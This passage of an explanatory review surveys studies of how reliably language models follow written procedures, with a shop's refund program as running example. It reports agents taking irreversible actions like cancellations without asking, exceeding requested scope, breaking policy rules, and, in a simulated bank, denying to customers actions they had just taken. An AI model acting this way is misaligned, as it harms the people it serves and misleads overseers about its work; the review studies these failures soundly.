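Tests that move prompts between models fit this explanation, though none of them examines gaps directly. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), the prompt tuned for Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite produced the largest gain on its own model but made five of the seven other models worse. The prompt tuned for Jev 1.13 improved all seven others, by between 0.18 and 3.10 points. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) moved tuned system prompts between models on a language-inference test, and accuracy fell by 1.4% on average. In *No Loss, No Gain* (2025), prompts tuned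 for DeepSeek-V3 usually helped Llama 3.3 and GPT-4.1 too, but less than they helped DeepSeek-V3.

The most relevant of these tests may be *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026), which cut a prompt's worked examples down to the minimum that one model needed. Five other models averaged 96.7% accuracy with the short prompts from gemma-2-9b-it. But the very shortest prompts didn't contain enough information for other models, while the original model could presumably supply the rest itself.

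### Stating everything

Models can become less reliable at meeting each requirement when a prompt states many of them, which limits how much it helps to write down every requirement. Yang and colleagues tested prompts that stated between one and 19 of a task's 20 requirements. Models met a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one stated. With 19 stated, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama 3.3.

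Part of that loss came from conflicting requirements. Asking for an explanation a beginner could follow made models up to 41 points less likely to describe error handling or the libraries the code needs. The code task also had a 500-word limit, while many of its other requirements called for more text. But models met some requirements less often even when there was no obvious conflict. GPT-4o's use of analogies and examples, for instance, fell by 81.3 points.

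Even so, models on average meet a requirement more often when a crowded prompt states it than when the prompt leaves it out. In the health and lesson-planning tasks, models met requirements 78.5% of the time when the prompt stated 19 of them, and met unstated requirements only 59.5% of the time. Leaving a requirement out makes sense mainly when the model already meets it by default, though the next version of the model may not.

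Newer models can handle far longer lists, at least of simple instructions. In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz and colleagues (2025) asked 20 models to write a business report that included up to 500 specified words. The best model included 68% of the 500. Arize, a company that sells tools for monitoring agents, describes a May 2026 repeat of the test in its post *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*. The new models did so well at 500 words that Arize made the test harder. GPT-5.5 included about 99% of the words on lists of up to 5,000, apart from one dip. DeepSeek V4 Pro began to miss words at about 750, and Claude Opus 4.7 included about half at 5,000.

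Arize concludes that authors can now put very detailed instructions in a single skill file. Its test doesn't fully support this, as Arize partly acknowledges. Including the word "revenue" rarely makes it harder to include "logistics", but a rule about refunds can easily affect a rule about approvals.

In a stricter test, Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, had models write a short essay under 10 to 160 rules and passed an essay only if it broke none of them. Five rules covered things like length and the closing sentence, and the others required or prohibited particular words. Claude Sonnet 5 passed 94% of the time with 10 rules, 75% with 20, 24% with 40 and never with 80. None of the other four models passed more than 2% of the time with 80 rules.

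These results are compatible with Arize's, because small error rates add up over many rules, as they do over repeated runs. A model that followed each rule independently 99% of the time would obey all of 10 rules 90% of the time, but all of 80 only 45% of the time. But this can't fully explain Sonnet's results. Sonnet obeyed all of 10 rules 94% of the time, which implies about 99.4% for each rule. At that rate it would obey all of 40 rules 77% of the time, but it did so only 24% of the time. Each rule must have become harder to follow as the list grew, perhaps because so many required words are difficult to fit into a fixed length.

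How much of the answer a rule covers also matters. In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) had models write documents under up to 80 constraints. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.96 when each constraint applied to one section, but 0.71 when the constraints applied to the whole document, even though there were far fewer of them. No model exceeded 0.85 on the whole-document constraints. The scores depend partly on a judge model that agreed only moderately well with people, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the shop should attach each rule to the step it governs.

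There is no single limit on how many instructions a model can follow. Kutomanov (2026) points out in *Instruction Capacity* that tests use instructions of different difficulty, and that adding more often makes the task itself harder. Kutomanov's survey of earlier work includes AgentIF, a 2025 test based on real agent applications, whose instructions were long and had many conditions. The best model fully followed fewer than 30% of them. The shop could add a dozen lines to its program without much risk from length alone, but a company with a hundred interacting rules has more reason to worry.

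### Asking or guessing

No author will think of every case, so it matters whether a model notices a gap and asks about it. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares missing information with ambiguous wording across 48 computer tasks. Each task has one complete version and six others, each of which makes the goal, the context or the constraints either ambiguous or missing. Five models ran every version three times in each of four harnesses. The researchers judged every result against the complete version, even if the agent had never seen the relevant rule.

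| Version of the task | Completed (%) | Obeyed constraints (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0 | 98.7 | 76.5 |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9 | 94.3 | 25.0 |
| Goal missing | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4 | 91.7 | 27.8 |
| Context missing | 21.0 | 91.9 | 19.4 |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3 | 46.6 | 33.7 |
| Constraints missing | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 |

Missing information did more harm than ambiguous information in all three categories. Agents that weren't told the rules finished as many tasks as agents with complete instructions, but they broke a rule in every task they finished. This reflects less badly on the agents than it may seem to, because the researchers had provided tools that made the missing rules easy to break, and a person might have used them too.

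Agents that asked a question never got a reply, so some of the failures in the table were sensible decisions to stop and ask. To estimate the value of a reply, the researchers replaced those runs with the same agent's results on the complete task. This raised success by 24.1 points when the goal was missing, but by only 3.2 when the constraints were missing. An agent can tell when it has no goal, but it has little reason to ask about a constraint it has never seen.

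The refund program could have either kind of gap. An agent handling a customer with an earlier complaint can notice that it has no instruction for her. But if the owner had forgotten to write step 4, the agent would refund $400 without a manager's approval, and nothing in the text would suggest that a step was missing.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, tested how much a clue matters. In one task, a user asks an agent to cancel Sophia Silva's flight reservation, but there are two under that name. The search displayed either both reservations, one reservation and a count of two, or one reservation with no sign of the other. The table shows how often agents cancelled a reservation or took a similar irreversible action without asking.

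| What the search returned | 36 earlier models (%) | Newest models (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Both records | 20 | 0 |
| One record and a count of two | 54 | 0 |
| One record only | 79 | 93–100 |

When given the number of reservations, the newest models (Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra) always looked up the second record and then never acted. Without that number, they went ahead nearly every time. Zhao and colleagues prove that even a more capable model could avoid this mistake only by asking every time, including when there is just one reservation. If everything an agent can read is the same whether there are one or two reservations, it must be equally likely to act in both situations before it asks its first question.

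Older models often guessed even when an instruction was plainly incomplete. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 2,208 versions of routine maintenance requests. Many left the target or scope unclear, such as a request to delete "the old one" when several items matched. In 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs where an agent acted, it changed the wrong thing or did more than necessary. Hints that a mistake would affect a shared or live system barely made the agents more cautious.

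An agent can sometimes fill a gap in its instructions by checking its environment. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), in *Implicit Intelligence*, tested 16 models on 205 requests with unstated requirements that an agent could discover. For example, an agent asked to delete old documents should keep any that have no backup. The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3% of cases. The researchers kept only requests that at least one leading model had failed, so models should do better on everyday requests.

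The shop could add a line telling the agent to ask a manager about any case the program doesn't cover. When Zhao and colleagues told the earlier models to do only what the user's words authorized, the share that acted after seeing a count of two fell from 54% to 9%. But most of those models also became much less willing to act when there was only one reservation and no reason to hesitate. Prompting alone also caused problems in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026), where models asked about every query or asked questions too vague to help. Training may work better. An agent trained in *CLEAT* (2026) asked about 85.6% of incomplete instructions and was right about whether to ask in 84% of cases.

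The agent also needs someone who can answer its questions. In most of these experiments, the user knew the missing information, such as which flight to cancel. The customer with the cracked lamp doesn't know how the shop treats people who have complained before, and she has a personal stake in the answer. Only the owner or a manager can settle the question, and the five lines give the agent no reason to contact either unless a refund exceeds $100.

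## Why do models fail at programs whose meaning is clear?

Suppose the owner clarifies every vague word and fills every gap in the refund program, then writes a sixth step telling the model to add each refund to the day's running total. Any competent reader would understand this step the same way. A model might still add incorrectly, start from an old total, leave out a refund or stop before the end. These are execution errors, which are mistakes on a step that has one right answer.

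To separate execution errors from misreadings, researchers use programs in which every step is explicit and ordinary software can calculate the correct result. In an early test of this kind, *Executing Natural Language-Described Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2024) wrote out 30 algorithms from a standard textbook as numbered English steps and had three models run each on ten random inputs. One was binary search, which finds a number in a sorted list by repeatedly checking the middle and discarding the half that can't contain it. GPT-4 got every answer right on 26 of the algorithms, while two GPT-3.5 models averaged about 35%. The other four needed heavy arithmetic, and all three models failed on every input. GPT-4 still followed the steps in order but wrote down wrong numbers and carried on.

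When Zheng and colleagues replaced the English steps with Python code, GPT-4's score on the 26 algorithms fell to 65.4%. The English version required the model to write out each value as it went, while the code let it skip steps, so the drop doesn't show that English is clearer than Python. The inputs were also small, with at most ten items in a typical list, so the test is weak evidence of how models handle long programs.

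### Fifty-five thousand arithmetic procedures

*When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (Panda, Kadasi and colleagues, 2026) tested models on programs of up to 95 steps that used only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Here is one of the paper's short procedures, with 6 and 3 as the inputs and the correct results filled in.

- Start: S1 = 6, S2 = 3
- Step 1: S3 = S1 + S2 = 9
- Step 2: S4 = S3 − S2 = 6
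- Step 3: S5 = S4 ÷ S2 = 2
- Step 4: S6 = S5 × S3 = 18
- Step 5: S7 = S6 − S4 = 12

The model gets the steps and the inputs but not the results, and it has to return S7. Step 5 needs S4, the result from three steps earlier, so its look-back distance is three. When the maximum look-back distance is one, each step uses only the latest result and the second input, and the model can ignore everything else. When the maximum is seven, a step may need any of the last seven results.

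The researchers generated 55,000 procedures with different lengths, operations, inputs and look-back distances, and ran each once on 15 models at temperature zero. The models ranged from 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) to about 1.1 trillion. On average, they got 63% of the 5-step procedures right and 20% of the 95-step ones. Accuracy fell by more than 55 percentage points for six models, including the very large Kimi-K2.5. Mistral 7B and Olmo 3 7B barely declined because they got almost nothing right at any length. Size was a poor guide to accuracy, since OpenThinker2, with 7 billion parameters, averaged 49% and Sarvam, with 30 billion, averaged 12%.

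A longer look-back also made the task harder. Among ten models that usually wrote out their steps, accuracy on procedures with mixed operations fell from 32% at a look-back of one to 22% at seven.

Accuracy fell with length even when every value stayed below 100, from 60% on procedures of 5 to 15 steps to 34% on those of 85 to 95 steps. Harder arithmetic could explain some of the overall decline, because repeated multiplication can produce enormous numbers, including one result above 10^190.

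### How the runs went wrong

Some runs ended without an answer in the required format. The share of runs with a usable answer was 25 percentage points lower at 95 steps than at 5. Missing answers made up 29% of failures on the shortest procedures and 43% on the longest. The longer the procedure, the more often models also wrote out fewer steps than it contained.

For the ten models that usually showed their working, Panda and colleagues checked each step against the model's own earlier values, so a mistake counted only once even if it made later values wrong. The average share of steps before the first mistake fell from 89% in 5-step procedures to 28%, or about 27 steps, in 95-step ones.

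The most common first mistake was an arithmetic slip. In the shop, that would be adding $95 to $410 and getting $515. Models also made state-tracking errors, in which they used the wrong earlier value, swapped two values or skipped a step. An example would be adding the $95 to yesterday's total. State-tracking errors rose from 23% to 36% of first mistakes as procedures grew longer.

The table shows how five of the models' runs went, as percentages of the runs in which they showed some working.

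| Model | No mistake | Arithmetic slip first | Wrong or swapped values first | Wrong operation first | Skipped a step or stopped early first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenThinker2-7B | 47 | 36 | 12 | 1 | 4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 37 | 35 | 22 | 2 | 5 |
| Magistral Small (24B) | 34 | 59 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Sarvam-30B | 26 | 19 | 21 | 3 | 31 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano (30B) | 24 | 32 | 37 | 4 | 4 |

Nemotron most often confused its values, while Sarvam tended to skip steps or stop. Magistral rarely did either but calculated imprecisely. Many of its errors were tiny, and raising the allowed error from 0.1% to 1% increased the share of steps before its first mistake from 52% to 85%. A calculator would therefore help Magistral much more than Sarvam.

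A run can also contain a mistake and still end with the right answer, which happened in 12–20% of runs for seven of the ten models. One reason is that some steps don't affect the answer. In another of the researchers' examples, no later step uses S6, so the answer can be right even if S6 is calculated wrongly.

The study covered only arithmetic, with no branches like the "otherwise" in the refund program. It gave the models no tools and included no commercial frontier models. The prompt was also not perfectly clear, as the researchers acknowledge, because it required both a full set of steps and an output containing only the answer. This ambiguity may be why gpt-oss-120b, which had the highest overall accuracy at 60%, showed its steps in only 15.5% of runs.

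Execution can also be much more reliable than the average suggests. On an easier group of procedures, with inputs between 0 and 1 and a look-back of one, DeepSeek-V3.2 carried out every step correctly in 99.3% of its runs. These procedures averaged 50 steps, so it made a mistake about once in 7,000 steps. Sarvam carried out every step correctly in only 44% of its runs on the same group.

### How small error rates add up

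Errors accumulate over the steps of a program as they do over repeated runs. If a model carries out each step correctly with probability p, independently of the others, all n steps succeed with probability p^n. With p = 0.99, the chance of completing 95 steps correctly is 0.99^95, or 38%. To succeed 90% of the time, a model would need p = 0.9^(1/95), or about 99.9% per step.

| Accuracy per step | Success over 5 steps | Over 95 steps | Over 1,000 steps | Steps until success falls to 50% |
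|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 38% | 0.004% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 91% | 37% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99.95% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 |

A model that makes a tenth as many mistakes per step can complete about ten times as many steps with the same chance of success. A difference between two models that is too small to notice in a short program can therefore determine whether a long one works.

The averages from Panda and colleagues don't fit this rule with a single value of p. An accuracy of 63% over 5 steps implies a per-step accuracy of 0.63^(1/5), or about 91%, while 20% over 95 steps implies 0.20^(1/95), or about 98%. At 91% per step, only about one in 6,500 of the 95-step procedures would succeed, but one in five did.

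Averaging very different models can by itself make accuracy per step appear to rise with program length, so this pattern doesn't show that models become more accurate at each step in longer programs. Suppose half of the models have an accuracy of 99.9% per step and the other half 80%. Their average success rate is 66% over 5 steps, which implies 92% per step. Over 95 steps, the weak models almost never succeed, but the strong ones still do 91% of the time. The average is then 45%, which implies 99% per step, although neither group's accuracy per step has changed. Mixing easy additions with hard multiplications has a similar effect even for a single model.

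Formatting failures also lower the implied accuracy per step for short procedures, because a model that omits its answer fails no matter how few steps there are. This is probably a smaller effect. If missing answers cause about 29% of the failures at 5 steps, excluding those runs raises the implied accuracy only from 91% to about 93% per step. In long procedures, mistakes that don't affect the final answer make the steps look more accurate than they were.

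The records of individual steps give a better estimate. If p is constant, the expected share of steps before the first mistake is (p + p² + … + p^n)/n. The observed 89% at 5 steps implies that p is about 96%, and the 28% at 95 steps implies about 97%. Averaging over strong and weak models should have made the second figure noticeably higher, so the small difference suggests that some models became less accurate per step in longer procedures.

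### Do mistakes lead to more mistakes?

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested whether accuracy per step stays constant. They gave models a dictionary that paired five-letter words with numbers. On each turn, a model received one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total, much like the shop's sixth step. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. When answering without writing out any working, nearly all the models got the first turn right, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake.

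Models also became less accurate on individual turns as the conversation went on, even though Sinha and colleagues didn't count a turn as wrong just because it started from a wrong total. To test whether the length of the text or the mistakes in it caused this decline, the researchers rewrote the record of earlier turns so that a chosen share of the totals were wrong. With a fully correct record, models with more than 200 billion parameters were still nearly perfect at turn 100, but they did worse as the share of wrong totals rose.

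The researchers call this self-conditioning, and suggest that it happens because models are trained to produce likely continuations of a text, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more. Because one mistake raises the chance of another, the compounding rule's assumption that mistakes are independent doesn't hold. Qwen3's thinking models, which write out their reasoning before each answer, didn't show the effect even when every earlier total was wrong.

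In a separate test, the researchers measured how many additions each model could carry out in one answer with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432, Grok 4 managed 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. By the compounding rule, GPT-5 made about one mistake in 9,750 steps and Gemini about one in 540. On ten additions, both would have been right at least 98% of the time, so someone who tried only that many would hardly have noticed a difference.

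### Failing with the algorithm supplied

Three months earlier, in June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple had reported a more dramatic failure in *The Illusion of Thinking*. They gave reasoning models puzzles of increasing size. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg as a spare and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, so eight disks take 255. Models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 solved the small versions, but their accuracy dropped to nearly zero at around eight or nine disks. When the researchers put an algorithm for solving the puzzle into the prompt, the models still failed at about the same size. The same happened with a second puzzle, Checker Jumping.

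The paper set off a public argument about whether these models can reason at all. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, objected that the tests had measured things other than reasoning. A third puzzle, about ferrying pairs of people across a river, had no solution for six or more pairs with a three-person boat, yet the models scored zero for not solving it. Models also cut long answers short on purpose, and one wrote that it was stopping to keep its answer from getting too long. When Lawsen asked for a short program to print the moves for 15 disks, several models nearly always wrote a correct one, though there were only a few trials.

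The objection about the river puzzle was correct, and Shojaee and colleagues dropped the impossible cases from a later version. The objection about length is less convincing, because by Lawsen's own estimate the models had room to list the moves for at least 12 disks. With only eight disks, they typically made their first illegal or mistaken move after about 40 or 50 moves.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, shortened each answer by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. The model still began to fail at around eight disks. Yet it reliably solved the river puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which can take 200 moves, so the number of steps can't be the only thing that matters. With a larger boat, the solution can probably repeat one simple pattern, which leaves less to keep track of.

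Sinha and colleagues interpret the Tower of Hanoi failures as execution errors because the models began with many correct moves and so seemed to know the plan. The programs that models wrote for Lawsen support this interpretation. The experiment with the supplied algorithm is weaker evidence than it appears, because the prompt offered the algorithm as a scratchpad that the model "can use", so models could ignore it. For Checker Jumping, the algorithm was a search that tries moves and goes back when they fail, which left most of the work to the model. The arithmetic procedures test execution better because they specify every step.

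### Asking for the result alone

An author can also state the result they want and leave the procedure to the model. *Empirical Computation* (Tang, Liu and Böhme, 2025) tested this by asking Gemma 4, a model small enough to run on a laptop, to sort lists of numbers. The model became less accurate as the lists grew, and its mistakes included dropping, repeating and adding numbers. With its thinking mode on, it was right more than 90% of the time at every length they could test, though they ran each test only 15 times.

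The form of the input greatly affected accuracy, even when the task's meaning and right answer stayed the same. Without thinking, the model sorted 20 numbers correctly more than 95% of the time when they were spelled out in English, but less than 1% of the time when they were spelled out in German. The researchers note that models do better with languages that are common online. German is not rare online, so the order of its number words, such as "zweiundvierzig" (two-and-forty) for 42, may also have contributed.

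Tang, Liu and Böhme point out that such errors are hard to repair. If a sorting program written in code has a bug, a programmer can find and correct the faulty line, which fixes every similar case, but this experiment had no faulty line to correct.

### Longer tasks in 2026

More recent tests show that models can carry out long procedures exactly, but not dependably. Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, had gpt-oss-120b calculate an MD5 hash, a 32-character code that depends on every letter of a text. The tools did the arithmetic over 196 calls, and the model had to pass four large numbers from each call to the next in the right order. A model that got each call right 99% of the time would get the whole hash right 14% of the time.

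On the more successful of two servers, 34 runs produced a code, and 21 of those codes were correct. Another 71 runs produced no code, but these included development runs that the researchers had stopped. The success rate was between 20% and 62%, depending on how many of the 71 count as failures. The rate collapsed when the software didn't include the model's earlier reasoning in each call.

The most common new mistake in the failed runs was putting the four numbers in the wrong order. In seven long runs, the model skipped the same eight rounds of the calculation, rounds 40 to 47. Independent mistakes would not keep occurring in the same place, so this is further evidence against a constant chance of error at each step.

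In *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog*, Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim (2026) tested whether commercial frontier models could decide if a statement followed from a set of rules and facts. They wrote the rules in Prolog, a programming language for logic, to avoid the ambiguity of English. In English, one rule might be that a customer is owed a refund if the item is damaged and the order is recent, and other rules might define "damaged" and "recent". The depth of a problem is the number of rules in its longest chain.

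All eight models were nearly perfect on shallow problems, but beyond a depth of 10 most scored close to 50%, which is what guessing would achieve. GPT-5.5 did best, but its accuracy still fell to 67% at a depth of 20. Claude Opus 4.7 did about as well as GPT-5.5 up to a depth of 12, then declined sharply to near 50% at 22. An ordinary Prolog interpreter solved even the largest problems in half a second.

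Many of the models increasingly answered that the statement couldn't be proved, whether or not it could. GPT-5.5 often began the proof correctly and then claimed that a fact was missing when it was there. In 84 of the deepest problems, it correctly answered that the statement couldn't be proved, but it identified the missing fact in only 34 of them.

These problems are much longer than their depth suggests, because each rule can depend on several others. At a depth of 22, the rules and facts fill about 62,000 tokens, and the proof needs all of them. Most of the models could write at most 64,000 tokens, barely enough to copy the problem once, so Al-Negheimish and colleagues acknowledge that a larger limit might help. The output limit wouldn't explain all the errors, since four open models averaged only 70% at a depth of 10, where problems were only about 2,500 tokens long. When the researchers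 kept the length fixed at about 2,600 tokens, the same models' accuracy fell from 86% to 68% as the depth rose from 0 to 10. Both the amount of text and the number of dependent steps seem to matter.

Practical tasks show a similar decline. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of computer tasks, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20–24% of tasks that would take a person less than 45 minutes. No model completed more than 10% of those that would take well over two hours. Some of these failures come from misreading the screen or the request, so execution alone doesn't explain them all. Developers have since released stronger models, which can probably get further through a task before failing.

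The refund program is short enough that execution errors should be rare when each customer gets a separate run. With one mistake per 1,000 steps, a model would complete all six steps correctly 99.4% of the time. But if one agent served 200 customers in a single session and kept the running total itself, it would carry out about 1,200 steps and, at the same error rate, finish the session without a mistake only 30% of the time.

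## Does the software around the model change the result?

If the shop moves the same model and program to a different harness, the model receives different text, because each harness puts its own system prompt and tool descriptions ahead of the task. These can be much longer than the program. According to *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026), they come to about 16,600 tokens in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, 7,000 in the open-source OpenCode, and 800 in the minimal mini-SWE-agent.

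The tools also determine which steps a model can carry out. mini-SWE-agent offers a single tool that runs commands, while the other two add separate tools for searching and editing files. If the shop's new harness had no tool for contacting a manager, no model could get the approval that step 4 requires.

Long runs depend on how much history the harness keeps. Claude Code and OpenCode condense the earlier conversation when it grows too long. mini-SWE-agent keeps everything, and the run ends when the text exceeds the model's limit. Qwen3.8-27B exceeded its limit this way in 11 of 45 attempts at a set of hard programming tasks, though mostly on tasks that it also failed in the other two harnesses. Condensing can also cause errors by losing information. If the shop's agent kept a running total and the summary left out a refund, every later total would be wrong.

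### Does the model open the skill at all?

If the shop packages its program as a skill, the model has to choose to open it, and the harness affects that choice. As Dong and colleagues point out, the harness determines which folders to search, how to present the skill descriptions and how many of them fit. Harnesses also handle duplicate names differently. If a project and a user each have a skill called "refunds", Google's Gemini CLI and GitHub's Copilot CLI give priority to the project's version, Claude Code gives priority to the user's, and OpenAI's Codex lists both, according to *One Skill Too Many* (2026). The owner could update one copy while the agent kept using the other.

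Agents often don't open a relevant skill. *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals*, by the software company Vercel, reports that an agent given a skill with documentation for Vercel's web framework did not use it in 56% of test cases. In *mimeo* (2026), agents opened an installed skill in only 5 of 16 runs.

Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, made suitable skills available on 84 SkillsBench tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 opened at least one in 62% of runs, and Kimi K2.5 in 86%. The researchers attribute the difference to the harness, but Claude ran only in Claude Code and Kimi only in a harness called Terminus-2, so the difference could equally come from the models. Instructing Claude to open every skill raised its success rate from 51.2% to 55.4%, while adding unrelated skills lowered it to 43.5%. Kimi gained nothing from the same instruction.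 Unopened skills may be becoming less of a problem, since they usually weren't the main one in Li and colleagues' tests of mostly newer models.

An agent is more likely to miss a skill it needs when a task requires several. Lee, Lulla and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Skill Roulette* that an agent with an independent 60% chance of opening each of four skills would open all four only 13% of the time. They plan to run 20,400 trials with two models in each of four harnesses, which should help separate the model's effect on whether a skill gets opened from the harness's.

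The shop can avoid the problem by putting its program where the harness always loads it. *Cortex* (2026) contrasts skills with Claude Code's rules files, which the harness itself adds to the model's input. A program loaded this way takes up space in the input even when it isn't needed, but a refund policy applies to most of what the shop's agent does.

### One skill in three harnesses

Chen and colleagues ran their skills in OpenCode, in a general-purpose harness called OpenClaw, and in BareAgent, a minimal harness they built with tools only for reading files, writing files and running commands. In their detailed scores, which cover three models and a selection of tasks, results varied about as much between harnesses as between models. With the original skills, a model's scores in OpenCode and OpenClaw differed by up to 13 points. The researchers didn't compare these differences with repeated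 runs in one harness, so some of the variation may be chance.

Their most striking example is a task of scheduling a working day. Gemini 3 Flash scored 100 in BareAgent and 0 in OpenCode with the same skill. The model had to answer in JSON, a format that labels each piece of data with a key. In OpenCode it wrote one key incorrectly, and the software that checked the answer couldn't read any of it. Chen and colleagues attribute the mistake to OpenCode's longer system prompt, because OpenCode adds extensive tool documentation and BareAgent adds very little. That is plausible, though the harnesses also differ in their tools. The score of 0 doesn't mean that Gemini misunderstood the skill. In the shop, one malformed key in a request to the payment system could likewise block a refund that the model had correctly decided to give.

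The result also depends on the computer on which the agent runs. When a library was missing in Chen and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 4.6 overcame the problem with extra work, but the two Qwen models generated two to four times as much text as usual, mostly while trying workarounds that failed. A skill's author can list the software the skill requires, but can't know what is missing from each user's machine.

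### A bank's rules in five harnesses

*The Harness Is the Model* (Huyut, 2026) reports the closest test to the shop's situation. Four models handled customers of a simulated bank under a 1,746-word written policy. One rule capped fee refunds at €50 for ordinary customers and required the agent to pass larger requests to a supervisor. Ordinary software checked whether the agent took a forbidden action or missed a required one.

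Each model handled the same 156 cases in five harnesses. In the pipeline, software looked up all the relevant facts in advance, and the model returned a list of actions and a message to the customer. In the basic loop, the model called one tool at a time, with the whole policy in its prompt. The other three harnesses each changed one thing in the basic loop. One made the model search for the relevant parts of the policy, another added a long, harmless customer history, and the last had a second copy of the model review each action and message before it went through.

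| Harness | DeepSeek V4 Flash (% correct) | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Qwen3.8 Flash Next | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | 88.5 | 88.5 | 91.7 | 93.6 |
| Basic loop | 84.6 | 88.5 | 89.7 | 92.3 |
| Policy by search | 89.7 | 87.8 | 82.1 | 89.7 |
| Long history | 85.9 | 87.8 | 88.5 | 91.7 |
| Reviewer | 92.9 | 89.7 | 93.6 | 92.3 |

Qwen's results varied by 11.5 points, enough to move it from first place to last, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's varied by only 1.9. The harness had a statistically clear effect on two of the four models, but the evidence that its effect differs between models was weaker (p = 0.07). The 156 cases are four versions each of 39 situations, so they provide less independent evidence than 156 separate situations would.

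When agents had to search for the policy, they broke a rule in 17.1% of the runs in which they retrieved no relevant section, compared with 10.3% of the other runs. The reviewer cut violations from 9.6% to 6.4% without making the agents refuse more legitimate requests. Agents rarely broke rules about the order of steps, such as checking a customer's identity before disclosing a balance. They did so in 5 of 144 relevant runs when they had to search for the policy, and never in the pipeline, the basic loop or the loop with a long history. Rabanser and colleagues' tests, in which the sequence of actions varied, might suggest more violations of this kind. There may have been few here because the bank's policy stated the required order explicitly.

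No harness fixed the models' trouble with dates. A customer could withdraw from a loan within 14 days, and the agent had to work out from the signing date whether that period had passed. In every harness, agents handled only 67–71% of these cases correctly. The reviewer didn't help, presumably because it made the same mistake. Huyut had turned off the models' reasoning modes, so other models may do better. But the shop's 30-day limit needs the same calculation, and ordinary code can do it exactly.

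The harness also affected how often the agent denied its own actions. In 26% of the runs with a violation, the agent told the customer it hadn't done something it had just done. The figure was 41% in the pipeline, where the model wrote its list of actions before its message. Sometimes it noticed a date error partway through the message, after it had already listed the withdrawal. A scripted follow-up from the customer assumed the agent had refused, which may have encouraged these denials.

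### Is a change of harness worse than a rerun?

Liu and Han made the comparison missing from Chen and colleagues' experiment. They ran seven models in three harnesses (Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode) on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, and repeated many of the runs unchanged. Among the 45 hardest tasks, a rerun typically changed whether the model passed on 13%. Changing the harness also changed 13%, while changing the model changed 26%. No harness was consistently best.

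Some pairings of model and harness were exceptions. On the larger set of 445 easier tasks, Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses. When a response reached the maximum length, Claude Code prompted the model to continue, but OpenCode didn't. This ended 34 attempts in OpenCode, and all but one of them failed. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did better on the hard tasks in OpenCode, where it passed 27 of 45 in both runs, than in mini-SWE-agent, where it passed 21 and 20. On the easier tasks, its scores in those two harnesses differed by less than 2 points.

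The harness often affected cost more than success. GLM-5.3-Flash cost three to four times as much per attempt in Claude Code as in OpenCode, but did not clearly solve more tasks. For Claude Opus 5.5, the difference in cost was under 10%.

These results may be compatible with Huyut's. All three coding harnesses give the model the full problem and let it work until it finishes or reaches a limit, while Huyut's harnesses differed in whether the model had the full policy and whether anything checked its actions. If the shop moves between two well-made general harnesses, it may see little change beyond ordinary run-to-run variation. It has more reason to worry if the new harness makes the model search for part of the program or drops an approval check.

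### Writing the harness in English

Most harnesses are code, but much of that code expresses decisions people could state in English, such as when to check an answer or try again. Pan, Zou and colleagues moved those decisions into text that a model interprets in *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026). For the shop, the text might require a second agent to check every refund, allow one retry of a failed payment, and let the run end only when the log contains an entry.

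The system has four layers. The bottom layer is a simple agent whose only tool is a terminal. The second is a fixed set of English instructions for interpreting any harness text. These two layers form a shared runtime. The third is the replaceable harness text, which defines the stages, roles and stopping conditions. The fourth is ordinary code for operations that must be exact, such as running tests. The main agent reads the harness text and starts other agents to do the work.

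Pan and colleagues described three existing code harnesses in English. They then ran GPT-5.4-mini with the original code, with the English description as an ordinary prompt to Codex, and with that description in their own runtime.

| Benchmark | Code (% success) | English as a prompt | English in the runtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 67.0 | 77.0 | 73.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 36.0 | 57.3 | 53.9 |
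| OSWorld (desktop tasks) | 47.1 | 47.9 | 46.3 |

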